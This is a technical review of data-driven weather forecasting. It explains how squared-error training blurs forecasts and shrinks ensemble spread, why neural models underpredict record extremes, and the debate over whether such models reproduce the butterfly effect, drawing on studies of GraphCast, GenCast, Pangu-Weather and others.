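Averaging over possible outcomes blurs the forecast map. Suppose a storm with 20 m/s winds will cross exactly one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances. A forecast that puts the storm over the wrong town is off by 20 m/s at both towns, because it misses the storm at one and predicts a storm that doesn't happen at the other. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The squared errors add up to 800, against 0 if the forecast picks the right town, so choosing one town gives an expected squared error of 400. Forecasting no storm also gives 400. Forecasting 10 m/s over both towns gives only 200, so training favours this smeared storm.

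Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how much smoothing is optimal. Scale the real values so that their mean is 0 and their variance 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$ with reality. Its expected squared error is

$$s^2 + 1 - 2s\rho$$

which is lowest at $s=\rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability has an error of 1.00, no better than predicting the average every day. Halving its departures from the average cuts the error to 0.75.

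The calculation applies separately to each size of weather feature. Any global map is a sum of waves called spherical harmonics, from planet-sized ones down to waves a few grid cells long. At each wavelength, coherence takes the place of correlation, and squared error is lowest when the ratio of the forecast's amplitude to the real amplitude equals the coherence. Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so they fade from the forecast first.

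Subich and colleagues observed this in a coarse version of GraphCast during training. They tracked waves about 400 km long in the temperature at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up. The network first damped these waves, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. Their amplitude stayed close to the coherence throughout.

### What an ensemble of starting states recovers

The natural remedy is to perturb the starting state. The law of total variance shows how far this can go. Treat the starting state as a random variable $X$, because nobody knows it exactly. Then

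$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\right]$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of the outcome $Y$ is the variance of its conditional means given the starting state $X$, plus the average variance around those means. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) uses this law to separate kinds of uncertainty in Earth-science forecasts. A network trained on squared error returns $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ for each starting state, so an ensemble of such runs includes the variance of the means but not the variance around them.

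Suppose two starting states are equally likely given the evidence. The storm hits the town with a chance of 80% from state A and 20% from state B, so the overall chance is still 50% and the standard deviation of the wind is still 10 m/s. A perfect conditional-mean model forecasts 26 m/s from A and 14 m/s from B. An ensemble of these forecasts has a spread of only 6 m/s (variance 36), because it leaves out the variance of 64 around the two means. A large ensemble would have a spread-skill ratio of 0.6. No member reaches 30 m/s, so the ensemble gives the full storm a probability of zero when its true chance is 50%. Adding members would not help. Larger perturbations could raise the spread to 10 m/s, but only by overstating the uncertainty in the starting state.

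This loss occurs even if the network has learned the conditional mean perfectly. It comes on top of the network's own errors.

Tian, Le Coz and colleagues (2024) could measure the missing uncertainty in *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model*, which aimed to forecast winter wind speeds at 100 m several weeks ahead. Wind forecasts are poor at that range, but forecasts of Z500, which describes the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up, stay accurate for longer. Tian, Le Coz and colleagues trained a linear regression and a convolutional neural network on ERA5 to estimate the wind from Z500, then applied both to each member of ECMWF's sub-seasonal ensemble.

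The resulting wind ensembles were under-dispersed because Z500 explains only part of the wind's variance and both models return the average wind for a given flow pattern. Tian and colleagues therefore fitted a normal distribution to the models' errors on the training data and added 20 random draws from it to each member, which restored variance that the models had removed. With this noise included, the neural network was better than the linear regression only for about the first two weeks, after which the two performed similarly. Part of its advantage without the noise had come from differences in how much variance each model lost.

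The opposite experiment starts every member from the same state, which sets the variance of the means to zero, so a deterministic model has no spread. GenCast still worked relatively well when all its members started from the same ERA5 state. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast, so its members can differ even with the same starting state.

In an early neural ensemble, *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* found that members with perturbed starting states had a spread much smaller than the error of their mean. The loss function was probably not the only cause, because the starting states came from ERA5's ensemble, which was moderately under-dispersed.

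### One short step or several days

The variance lost in training grows with the lead time used in the loss. Outcomes vary around the conditional mean only because the network's input describes the atmosphere incompletely. That input is a best estimate on a grid with cells tens of kilometres wide, and many real atmospheres fit it. After six hours those atmospheres still differ mainly in their smallest features, so their mean is close to real weather. After several days they have diverged, and their mean is blurred.

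Training a network on single 6-hour steps does little to smear the storm, because the storm's next position is fairly certain at every step. The rollout moves it along one track to one town. A network trained on its error three days later learns to lower the average error over both tracks, and the forecast with the lowest average error is 20 m/s in both towns. Single-step training still smooths the forecast slightly, and this smoothing can build up over a rollout.

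Brenowitz and colleagues note that the starting state of a chaotic system eventually stops being useful for predicting it, so at very long lead times the best forecast by squared error is the climate average, whatever the starting state. They regard training on long lead times, averaging over time and averaging an ensemble as roughly equivalent ways to reduce a forecast's variance.

Small errors grow too slowly in these models. This is a separate problem from the variance that the loss averages away, and researchers also disagree about whether the loss explains it.

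### Testing deterministic models with lagged ensembles

Comparing the spread of different deterministic models is awkward because every ensemble needs perturbations, and the choice of perturbations affects the result. Brenowitz and colleagues avoided that choice by reviving the lagged ensemble, a method from 1983.

Their version had nine members, all forecasts for the same moment, with starting times 12 hours apart. For a nominal lead time of five days, the oldest member started seven days before the target and the newest three days before. The method needs no perturbations and can score any archive of past deterministic forecasts. It can't produce real forecasts, because four of its members start after the nominal starting time.

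The newer members are more accurate than the older ones, so even a perfect model need not have a spread-skill ratio of 1. The team therefore used the lagged ensemble of ECMWF's physics-based model as the reference. As a check, they compared the CRPS of this lagged ensemble for Z500 at day 5 with that of ECMWF's real ensemble, and the two scores rose and fell together from date to date.

They then scored forecasts from January to October 2018. On the RMSE of single forecasts, GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model by a margin that grew with lead time, and Pangu-Weather beat it by less. As lagged ensembles, the three models were nearly tied on both ensemble-mean error and CRPS, and Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for Z500 at many lead times. GraphCast had the least spread for a given error.

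GraphCast and Pangu-Weather differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show why GraphCast has less spread. The team suspected the cause was GraphCast's training on rollouts of up to three days, and tested this on SFNO. They first trained the network on single 6-hour steps, then continued with rollouts of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps in turn, summing the squared error over all the steps. They scored the network at each stage.

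The RMSE of single forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa fell substantially as the training rollouts got longer, almost to the level of ECMWF's model. The CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean improved much less. Spread, measured against the error of the mean, fell at every stage, moving further from that of ECMWF's lagged ensemble. Training on longer rollouts acted like an ensemble average inside the network, lowering the error by removing variance. NVIDIA had released the 11-step network, which had the least spread, as FourCastNet v2-small.

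Each stage also added training time, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of longer rollouts from that of more training. But extra training on single steps probably would not reduce spread so consistently, and GraphCast's developers had already noticed that long rollouts blurred its forecasts.

A network's internal resolution also affects the forecast spread. Many of these models compress the 0.25° input onto a coarser internal grid to save computing. SFNO normally shrinks it by a factor of 6, and researchers trained versions with factors of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 (no compression). Less compression gave more spread relative to error in several variables, but did not make the forecasts significantly more skilful. Training on 64 graphics processors took 6.9 hours with a factor of 6, 8 hours with a factor of 2 and 89 hours with no compression.

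### A loss without the double penalty

If squared error causes the blur, a different loss should reduce it. Subich and colleagues wrote the squared error as a sum over wavelengths, where $P_f$ and $P_o$ are the power of the forecast and of the real weather at wavelength index $k$ and $C$ is their coherence:

$$\sum_k \left(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_f P_o}\,(1-C)$$

The squared difference measures the error in strength, where the forecast's waves are too weak or too strong. The remainder measures the error in position, where the waves are in the wrong place. Because the position error is multiplied by $\sqrt{P_f P_o}$, a model can reduce it by weakening its waves without placing them any better. To prevent this, Subich and colleagues replaced $\sqrt{P_f P_o}$ with the larger of $P_f$ and $P_o$. Weakening the waves then no longer reduces the position error, and it adds to the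 strength error.

In the earlier example, where the correlation is 0.5, the half-strength forecast has a lower squared error than the full-strength one, 0.75 against 1.00. Under the new loss, the full-strength forecast does better, scoring 1.00 against 1.25.

They started from the trained version of GraphCast that Google DeepMind had released for operational use and trained it further with the new loss, first on single steps and then on rollouts of up to 12 steps. This took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of this size from scratch. They tested it on data from 2022.

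The original model's five-day forecasts lost more than a quarter of the energy in waves shorter than about 1,250 km. The retrained model kept its energy at small scales, and its long forecasts eventually had too much below about 160 km. These two lengths are the paper's measure of sharpness before and after retraining. Comparing them overstates the gain somewhat, because variability is too weak below 1,250 km in the original model but too strong below 160 km in the retrained one.

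In nine-member lagged ensembles, the retrained model had more spread than the original while the error of the ensemble mean hardly changed. The CRPS improved for most variables. Subich and colleagues also continued training with ordinary squared error and with absolute error, to see how much of the gain came simply from more training:

| Training of GraphCast | Z500, day 5 (m²/s²) | Z500, day 7.5 (m²/s²) | Humidity at 700 hPa, day 5 (g/kg) | West–east wind at 850 hPa, day 5 (m/s) |
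|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 162.5 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| More squared error, 12 steps | 82.1 | 155.7 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Absolute error, 12 steps | 80.6 | 155.4 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| New loss, 1 step | 94.7 | 186.2 | 0.558 | 1.485 |
| New loss, 12 steps | 80.5 | 153.3 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

More than half of the day-5 improvement in CRPS for Z500 came from extra training with the old loss. Training on absolute error, which involves no spherical harmonics, did about as well as the new loss for Z500 at day 5 and better for humidity and wind. It also sharpened the forecasts a little, though they remained much too smooth.

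The version trained with the new loss on single steps had the most spread but the worst CRPS, because its forecasts were less accurate. Training on longer rollouts improved accuracy, and for most variables the spread-skill ratio at long lead times was close to that of the single-step version. In SFNO, by contrast, longer rollouts had steadily reduced the spread. The comparison suggests that long rollouts reduce spread mainly when the loss rewards smoothing.

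The retrained GraphCast is still deterministic. Its forecasts look more like real weather, but an ensemble of them still needs perturbations.

### Smoothing and extremes

Blur does the most harm where weather is both small-scale and intense. The original GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ian's position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but made the storm far too weak. Subich and colleagues found that its tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022 were too weak, and increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained version kept them about as strong as in ECMWF's analysis, where they are already somewhat too weak, and its position error was unchanged. It also forecast strong winds more realistically at North American weather stations. Both versions forecast extreme temperatures realistically, probably because temperature near the ground depends heavily on elevation, which the model always receives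 as a fixed map.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested deterministic models on weather beyond their training data. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

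GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on temperature over all cases at most lead times. For record-breaking events, HRES had lower errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time. The neural models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models cannot extrapolate properly and behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

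A conditional mean would also produce a straight line, without any cap. In the scaled setting used for the double penalty, a forecast with the optimal amount of smoothing averages $\rho^2 y$ when the outcome is $y$, so its shortfall, $(1-\rho^2)\,y$, grows in proportion to how extreme the outcome was. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that if an evaluation keeps only the cases that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average underpredicts them, and does so by more as the record margin grows.

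Scoring forecasts only on days with extreme outcomes can also reverse their ranking. Suppose a smoothed neural forecast has a correlation of 0.95 with reality, and a physics-based one has a correlation of 0.93 but realistic variability. Over all days, the neural forecast has the lower RMSE, at 0.31 standard deviations against 0.37. On days when the outcome is 4 standard deviations above average, the physics-based forecast has the lower RMSE, at 0.46 against 0.49.

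Zhang and colleagues knew of this bias, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, and ran other checks. They selected cases in which the forecasts, rather than the outcomes, exceeded the record. They also compared how many records each model correctly predicted at a given rate of false alarms, and HRES remained ahead. Blur also doesn't easily explain why the gap was widest at the shortest lead times, where blur is weakest.

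*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* separates the information in a forecast from its amplitude. For each place, it fits a statistical correction that turns each forecast into a probability distribution based on what followed similar forecasts, then scores the part of the distribution beyond the record. In 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. GraphCast's forecasts were too mild, but larger forecast values were still associated with larger outcomes. The correction was fitted to the same data used for scoring, which inflates every model's score, although a test on separate years largely kept the ranking. In a follow-up on 2022, all models started from the same analysis and were scored against it. HRES did best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones, which supports a more limited version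 of Zhang and colleagues' finding.

In later tests on 2022, neural ensembles missed fewer heat records than the physics-based ensemble IFS ENS, although Zhang and colleagues had also expected them to forecast records poorly because they learn from the same ERA5 data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared an operational version of GenCast and Google's newer WeatherNext 2 with IFS ENS over land. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of IFS ENS, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The difference was smaller when the forecasts were scored against weather stations instead of ECMWF's analysis, with 50–52% for the neural ensembles and 62–63% for IFS ENS.

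In the same study, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble on more than 80% of heat records and had a much lower error on them. Averaging can therefore make forecasts of heat records too cool even when the underlying model can extrapolate, though part of the gap may arise because HRES ran at a finer resolution than the ensemble members.

The results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis each contain more than 600,000 record cases in 2022, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the two neural ensembles lost much of their advantage, and IFS ENS did better at forecasting whether a record would be broken at midnight UTC. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that rankings of deterministic models for 2020 could reverse when only the reference changed. In their own comparison of four neural ensembles with IFS ENS,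 the neural ones did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, and their advantage on heat grew with the margin by which the record was broken. For wind, which blur affects more than temperature, the advantage shrank for the most extreme records and at longer lead times.

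## Do small errors in the starting state grow in these models as they do in the atmosphere?

Running a deterministic model from many starting states gives a useful ensemble only if the differences between those states grow about as fast as real forecast errors. In neural models, differences as large as today's errors in the starting state grow at roughly the right rate. Very small differences grow far too slowly, and researchers disagree about why.

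### The butterfly effect

In a simple chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially at a fixed rate, so reducing the starting error always extends the useful forecast. If errors double every day, halving the starting error adds one day and cutting it to a thousandth adds about ten. Chaos alone therefore does not limit how far ahead anyone can forecast.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that the smaller an error in the atmosphere's starting state, the faster it first grows. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones, so an error confined to small features grows very quickly and then spreads to larger ones. Each improvement in the starting state therefore extends the useful forecast by less than the last, which is the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

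A made-up example shows why the forecast range is then finite. Suppose errors in features 1,000 km wide take 5 days to ruin the forecast of the largest weather patterns. Errors in features 500 km wide take 3 days to spread to 1,000 km, and each time the width halves again, spreading to the next size up takes 60% as long. If the only errors are in features 125 km wide, the forecast lasts 5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.1 = 10.9 days. Confining the errors to features half as wide adds only 0.6 days. Even if the errors start in infinitely small features, the forecast lasts 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days.

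Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe error growth in three stages. Tiny errors first grow in thunderstorms and other places where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds no longer match in two simulations that began almost identically. Waves and the outflow from storm tops then spread the differences over wider areas, where they affect the winds around highs and lows. These wind differences keep growing, and after about two weeks even planet-sized patterns differ.

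Operational forecasts skip the early stages of error growth because their starting errors are already large and present in the high- and low-pressure systems. Earlier work by Selz and Craig with physics-based models suggests that the butterfly effect dominates only when starting errors fall to about 10% of their present size.

Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change, so researchers can assess the limit of predictability only inside a model, as Garny (2025) explains in *Intrinsic Predictability From the Troposphere to the Mesosphere Lower Thermosphere MLT*. They run pairs of simulations with slightly different starting states and measure how each pair diverges. The standard for judging neural models is therefore a detailed physics-based model, which has faults of its own.

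### Difference kinetic energy

The usual measure of divergence is difference kinetic energy (DKE), the variance of the wind across ensemble members:

$$\text{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

Here $u$ is the west–east wind and $v$ the south–north wind. Where both have a spread of 2 m/s, the DKE is 8 m²/s². Some papers use half this sum, which halves the values but doesn't change the growth rates. Researchers usually average DKE over the globe at 300 hPa (about 9 km up, near the jet stream) or 500 hPa.

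Difference kinetic energy (DKE) scales with the square of the differences between ensemble members, so making the starting differences a thousand times smaller makes the initial DKE a million times smaller. DKE saturates, or stops growing, when the members are no more alike than the weather on unrelated days. Researchers can also split DKE by wavelength to see whether differences begin in small features and spread to large ones, as the butterfly effect requires.

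DKE involves no observations. An ensemble can have realistic DKE growth and poor forecasts, or the reverse.

### Tests with very small perturbations

Two studies by Selz and Craig provide the main evidence. *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model developed by the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. The published dataset for that paper (2023) contains five experiments, each a five-member ensemble run for three days from 26 June 2021. Pangu-Weather and a coarse version of ICON each ran once with perturbations matching ECMWF's estimate of its own starting errors, and once with perturbations 0.1% of that size. A version of ICON with a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, ran only with the smaller perturbations.

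Tiny perturbations did not grow rapidly at first in Pangu-Weather. Taken literally, this would mean that forecasts could extend indefinitely, given an accurate enough starting state. With full-sized perturbations, error growth in Pangu-Weather broadly matched that in ICON, though Selz and Craig noted some remaining deficits.

In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested whether newer designs do better. They used the same date, when thunderstorms were active over North America, and added five models to Pangu-Weather: GraphCast, version 2 of FourCastNet (the SFNO network), Aurora, NeuralGCM and the diffusion model GenCast. Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion weights and was pretrained on a mixture of forecasts, analyses and climate simulations. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a neural network only for smaller processes such as clouds. Selz and Craig gave every GenCast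 member the same random numbers, so the members differed only in their starting state.

In ICON at 2.5 km, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, from a millionth to about a tenth of the starting DKE of an ensemble with full-sized initial perturbations. Growth then slowed, and after about 48 hours it settled at roughly one doubling a day. At that later rate, DKE would have grown only slightly in the first 12 hours.

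The neural models fell into two groups, depending on the model and on the type of processor:

| Models | First 12 hours | Match with the uncertainty pattern of IFS ENS (correlation) | Share of growth from divergent wind | Implied limit of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON, all grids | Very fast growth | About 0.2 | Above 50% | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | Slow growth or slight shrinkage | Above 0.5 | 30–40% | None |
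| GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Some extra growth, from numerical noise | Varies | Below 50% | 15–17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM; unclear for the others |

If storms are the source of the early error growth, divergent wind should dominate that growth. Divergent wind flows into or out of an area, as at the top of a thunderstorm, rather than circling a high or low. It did dominate in ICON, and the differences between ensemble members appeared mainly where rain fell. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences appeared where they do in an ordinary ensemble with large perturbations.

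The faster growth in the last row came from numerical noise rather than the weather. Neural models use low-precision arithmetic on graphics processors to save time, and the rounding errors can be larger than a 0.1% perturbation. Some calculations also vary slightly from run to run. On ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's DKE fell to about a fifth. The differences between forecasts were spread evenly over the map instead of being concentrated where it rained. At small scales, they stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level real differences would reach.

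To find the limit of predictability, Selz and Craig ran 45-day ensembles with ten perturbation sizes, from 100% down to 0.1%, and recorded when DKE reached a quarter of its saturated value. They ran ICON on grids of 20, 40 and 80 km because the 2.5 km version needed too much computation. ICON's predictability range grew steadily as the perturbations shrank from 100% to 10%. Below 10%, the differences initially grew faster, and the range increased less and less. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the growth rate was the same at every perturbation size, so the range kept increasing. The range levelled off in GraphCast and NeuralGCM, but only because rounding noise kept the differences from getting smaller.

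GraphCast's error growth bears on a claim that the two-week limit is too pessimistic. Vonich and Hakim (2025) started GraphCast forecasts from adjusted states, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. These forecasts followed the real weather, so the result is more than a property of GraphCast's error growth. But the adjustments, which on average mainly strengthened the Hadley circulation (the overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics), partly made up for GraphCast's own faults. Tiny errors also grow too slowly in GraphCast, so its forecasts are weak evidence of how long the atmosphere stays predictable. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question.

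Smoothness cannot fully explain the missing growth. Most of the neural models produce wind fields about as smooth as those of ICON on an 80 km grid, and that version of ICON still showed every feature of the butterfly effect, though less strongly. Even on a coarse grid, a physics-based model has formulas for convection that react to small changes in heat and moisture. GenCast, which has much more realistic small-scale energy than the other neural models, did not reproduce the effect either. The neural models' size and design made no clear difference, so Selz and Craig suspected the training data.

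### Training on imperfect analyses

Training data such as ERA5 come from data assimilation, which blends forecasts with observations. The difference between these data and the true atmosphere, called the analysis error, is a thousand times larger than the perturbations in these tests. Each training input is therefore consistent with many possible states of the atmosphere, and the network learns to predict the average of their outcomes. Selz and Craig conclude that such a model should give nearly the same forecast when its input changes by a tiny amount.

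Suppose a simplified storm drops 50 mm of rain if the humidity at some place exceeds 80%, and none otherwise. The analysis gives 80%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Two real atmospheres whose humidity differs by 0.005 points, or 0.1% of that error, have only a 0.04% chance of being on opposite sides of the threshold, but when they are, one gets 50 mm and the other nothing. The root mean square difference in rain is therefore 1 mm.

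A conditional-mean model forecasts 50 mm times the probability of the storm. Moving its input by 0.005 points changes that probability by 0.04 percentage points and the forecast by 0.02 mm, a response 50 times too weak.

With a perturbation of the full 5 points, the real atmospheres differ by 29 mm and the two forecasts by 17 mm, so the forecasts' response is still too weak, but only by a factor of 1.7. When the perturbation is a thousand times smaller, the difference between the forecasts shrinks almost a thousandfold, while the difference between the real atmospheres shrinks only 29-fold. The forecasts average over possible atmospheres, which removes the sharp threshold that made tiny errors grow so fast.

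### Coarse training data

In their August 2026 paper, Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead attribute the missing error growth to coarse-graining, meaning that the data leave out small features, fast changes or some variables altogether. They argue that this can explain the missing growth without errors in the analysis or averaging by the loss.

Their cleanest evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates weather with a few slow variables and many fast ones. It has 8 slow variables $X_i$, which stand for large-scale flow, and 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$ attached to each, 256 in all:

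$$\dot{X}_i = 20 - X_i + (X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1} - \sum_{j}Y_{i,j}$$

$$\dot{Y}_{i,j} = 100\,(Y_{i,j-1}-Y_{i,j+2})\,Y_{i,j+1} - 10\,Y_{i,j} + X_i$$

A dot marks a variable's rate of change, and the 20 is a constant push that keeps the system moving. The terms $-X_i$ and $-10\,Y_{i,j}$ represent friction, which is ten times as strong for the fast variables. The last term in each line links the slow and fast variables. The equations are known exactly, and the simulated data contain no observation errors.

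The team trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. In each set of six, three networks had only the slow variables and three had all the variables. Each group of three had one network each for time steps equivalent to 36 minutes, 3 hours and 6 hours of real weather.

The forecasting network with only slow variables and 6-hour steps behaved like Pangu-Weather in that it was accurate and its small errors grew at the same rate whatever their size. The network with all variables and 36-minute steps showed the rapid error growth of the original equations, but its error on the slow variables at 4.5 days was about seven times as large as the first network's.

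Growth rates for the slow variables show the same contrast. In equivalent weather time, tiny errors in these variables double in about 4 hours in the original equations and 3 hours in the network with all variables, but take about 30 hours in the network with only the slow variables and 6-hour steps. Shortening that network's step to 36 minutes only reduces the doubling time to 27 hours, because the fast variables are still missing.

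Networks that run backwards in time also support this argument. Friction and mixing erase small differences over time, so running the equations backwards should magnify them explosively, and in Lorenz 96 it does so almost at once. The backward networks for Lorenz 96 also blew up once they had all the variables and short time steps. Yet a network trained on ERA5 at 24-hour steps predicted past weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for future weather. That is possible only if the training data omit much of the small-scale motion where friction is strongest.

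### How far the explanations compete

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that optimising towards a conditional mean is not the main cause, since networks trained on squared error showed butterfly-like growth when the data were complete. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the conditional-mean explanation predicts the same result. In the complete Lorenz 96 system, each state has exactly one outcome, so the conditional mean is that outcome. When the fast variables are missing, many outcomes fit the same input, and training on squared error pushes the network towards their average.

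Generative models are a better test because they draw one possible outcome instead of an average. GenCast and a diffusion model that the team trained on simulated climate data both lacked the effect, so a model can evidently lack it without blurring its forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also say FourCastNet version 2 has little blur, but Selz and Craig found it the smoothest of all the neural models they tested.

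Tiny errors grew fast in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model with a grid spacing of about 300 km, but not in networks trained on 40 years of its output. That output involved no observations or analysis errors, so data assimilation cannot be the only cause of the slow error growth in the networks, although it may add to the problem in models trained on ERA5.

This does not refute Selz and Craig's broader argument, because they had already suggested that a network might learn the butterfly effect from one very long, detailed simulation, though they doubted that anyone could make the simulation long enough or the network large enough. Both explanations start from an input that does not fully determine the weather that follows, but Selz and Craig emphasise errors in the input, while Hassanzadeh and colleagues emphasise information missing from it.

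A second experiment by Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Pangu-Weather's four published networks unchanged. The team ran each network alone on its own output, rather than combining the four as usual, from one starting date in each month of 2020 and 2021. The ensembles had 16 members, with smooth random noise added to the starting states.

In the 24-hour network, perturbations grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. Small perturbations grew faster as the step shortened to 6, 3 and 1 hours, and the 1-hour network's growth curve came close to ICON's. In that network, the differences grew first in small features and then spread to larger ones. But its skilful lead time, the time until the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal Z500 falls below 0.6, was only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network.

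The team is right not to call this the real butterfly effect. The fastest early growth did not necessarily occur where it rained. At the smallest scales the spread exceeded the saturation level, and the network behaved unphysically near the poles, so the main results cover only latitudes up to 60°. Rounding noise is a less likely explanation, because the team used higher-precision arithmetic and confirmed that identical starting states gave identical forecasts.

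The 1-hour network also takes many more passes, 48 to reach 2 days compared with 9 for the 24-hour network to reach 9 days, so its own errors have far more chances to build up. The experiment shows that growth rate and skill change together, but not how much of the lost skill is due to the faster growth.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues still see an advantage in coarse data. A network can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without representing the small motions, which avoids their rapidly growing errors. If they are right, leaving out the small motions makes a single forecast more accurate but also removes one natural source of ensemble spread.

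Selz and Craig suggest a way to restore realistic growth of small errors, which is to train a model with built-in randomness on ensembles that a physics-based model has produced from tiny perturbations. The training would use the CRPS as its loss function. They expect such a model to work only for the perturbation size in its training data and to have little practical use in forecasting.

### Models that generate their own spread

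Models trained to produce ensembles need no perturbed starting states, so their error growth is a slightly different question. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with IFS ENS: AIFS ENS, GenCast, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and the random version of NeuralGCM. They ran 50 members of each for five days from 26 June 2021 and measured DKE at 500 hPa. Selz and Craig had chosen that date for its thunderstorms, and the results describe only this one summer case.

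For features about 4,000 and 40,000 km across, the neural ensembles did well. AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM started with less DKE than IFS ENS but caught up after about 12 hours, and their DKE then grew at the same rate. GenCast's DKE started close to that of IFS ENS and grew similarly. In all four, the peak of the differences moved towards larger features over time.

At scales of about 400 km, the differences in IFS ENS were already saturated at the start. Those in AIFS ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 also started near that level and stayed there, while those in NeuralGCM started at less than a tenth of it and never reached it. Chen and colleagues conclude that neural models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. At this scale, the evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM, because differences that start saturated cannot grow further. NeuralGCM also has the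 coarsest grid, at 1.4°, and its loss excluded the finest wavelengths.

This also does not test the strict butterfly effect, because the random noise in these models creates differences of ordinary forecast size from the first step. Selz and Craig avoided that by holding GenCast's random numbers fixed.

Chen and colleagues also tracked how energy moves between features of different sizes, which DKE does not measure. In IFS ENS, small features lost energy over 108 hours, and in NeuralGCM they lost less. Small features gained energy in AIFS ENS and GenCast, while in FourCastNet 3 the change stayed near zero apart from a bump at about 400 km. The team suggests the gains come from the noise AIFS ENS and GenCast use, which is drawn independently at each point. FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use noise that varies smoothly over space and time.

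*Good Forecast, Missing Physics* (2026), a summary of research by Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues, reports the same problem over a full year of forecasts from 2021. GenCast's spread grew realistically in highs, lows and typhoons, but its wind energy at scales below about 400 km gradually increased with lead time, whereas in ECMWF's physics-based models it decreased.

Kim and colleagues then split the wind into circulating and diverging parts. In real weather these parts have different strengths at such scales, but in GenCast they became equal, as they would in random noise. Four versions of GenCast and AIFS ENS all had this flaw, so it probably doesn't come from a fault in one particular network.

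GenCast's developers reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* that the energy in its forecasts at different wavelengths closely matched ERA5 at both 1 and 15 days. A forecast can match ERA5 closely at most wavelengths and still have too much energy at the smallest scales, which hold little of the total. Chen and colleagues also found realistic overall energy in GenCast, but their 1° grid cannot show features smaller than roughly 220 km.

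Deterministic models tend to have too little energy at small scales. *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather had less wind energy than ERA5 in features smaller than about 1,000 km. Built-in noise supplies the missing energy, but GenCast's results show that this energy does not necessarily represent real weather.

### Perturbations of realistic size

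For today's forecasts, the growth of large errors matters most. In the 2026 tests, DKE grew at similar rates in all the neural and physics-based models after about 48 hours, even though the starting perturbations were tiny. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that networks trained on ERA5 and PlaSim behaved much like physics-based models when the perturbations were large. ICON's growth rate was also constant for perturbations between 10% and 100% of current analysis error, so a neural model with a constant growth rate is qualitatively right in that range. *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023) reported at the time of the first study that measurement errors were still large enough to make the butterfly effect comparatively negligible.

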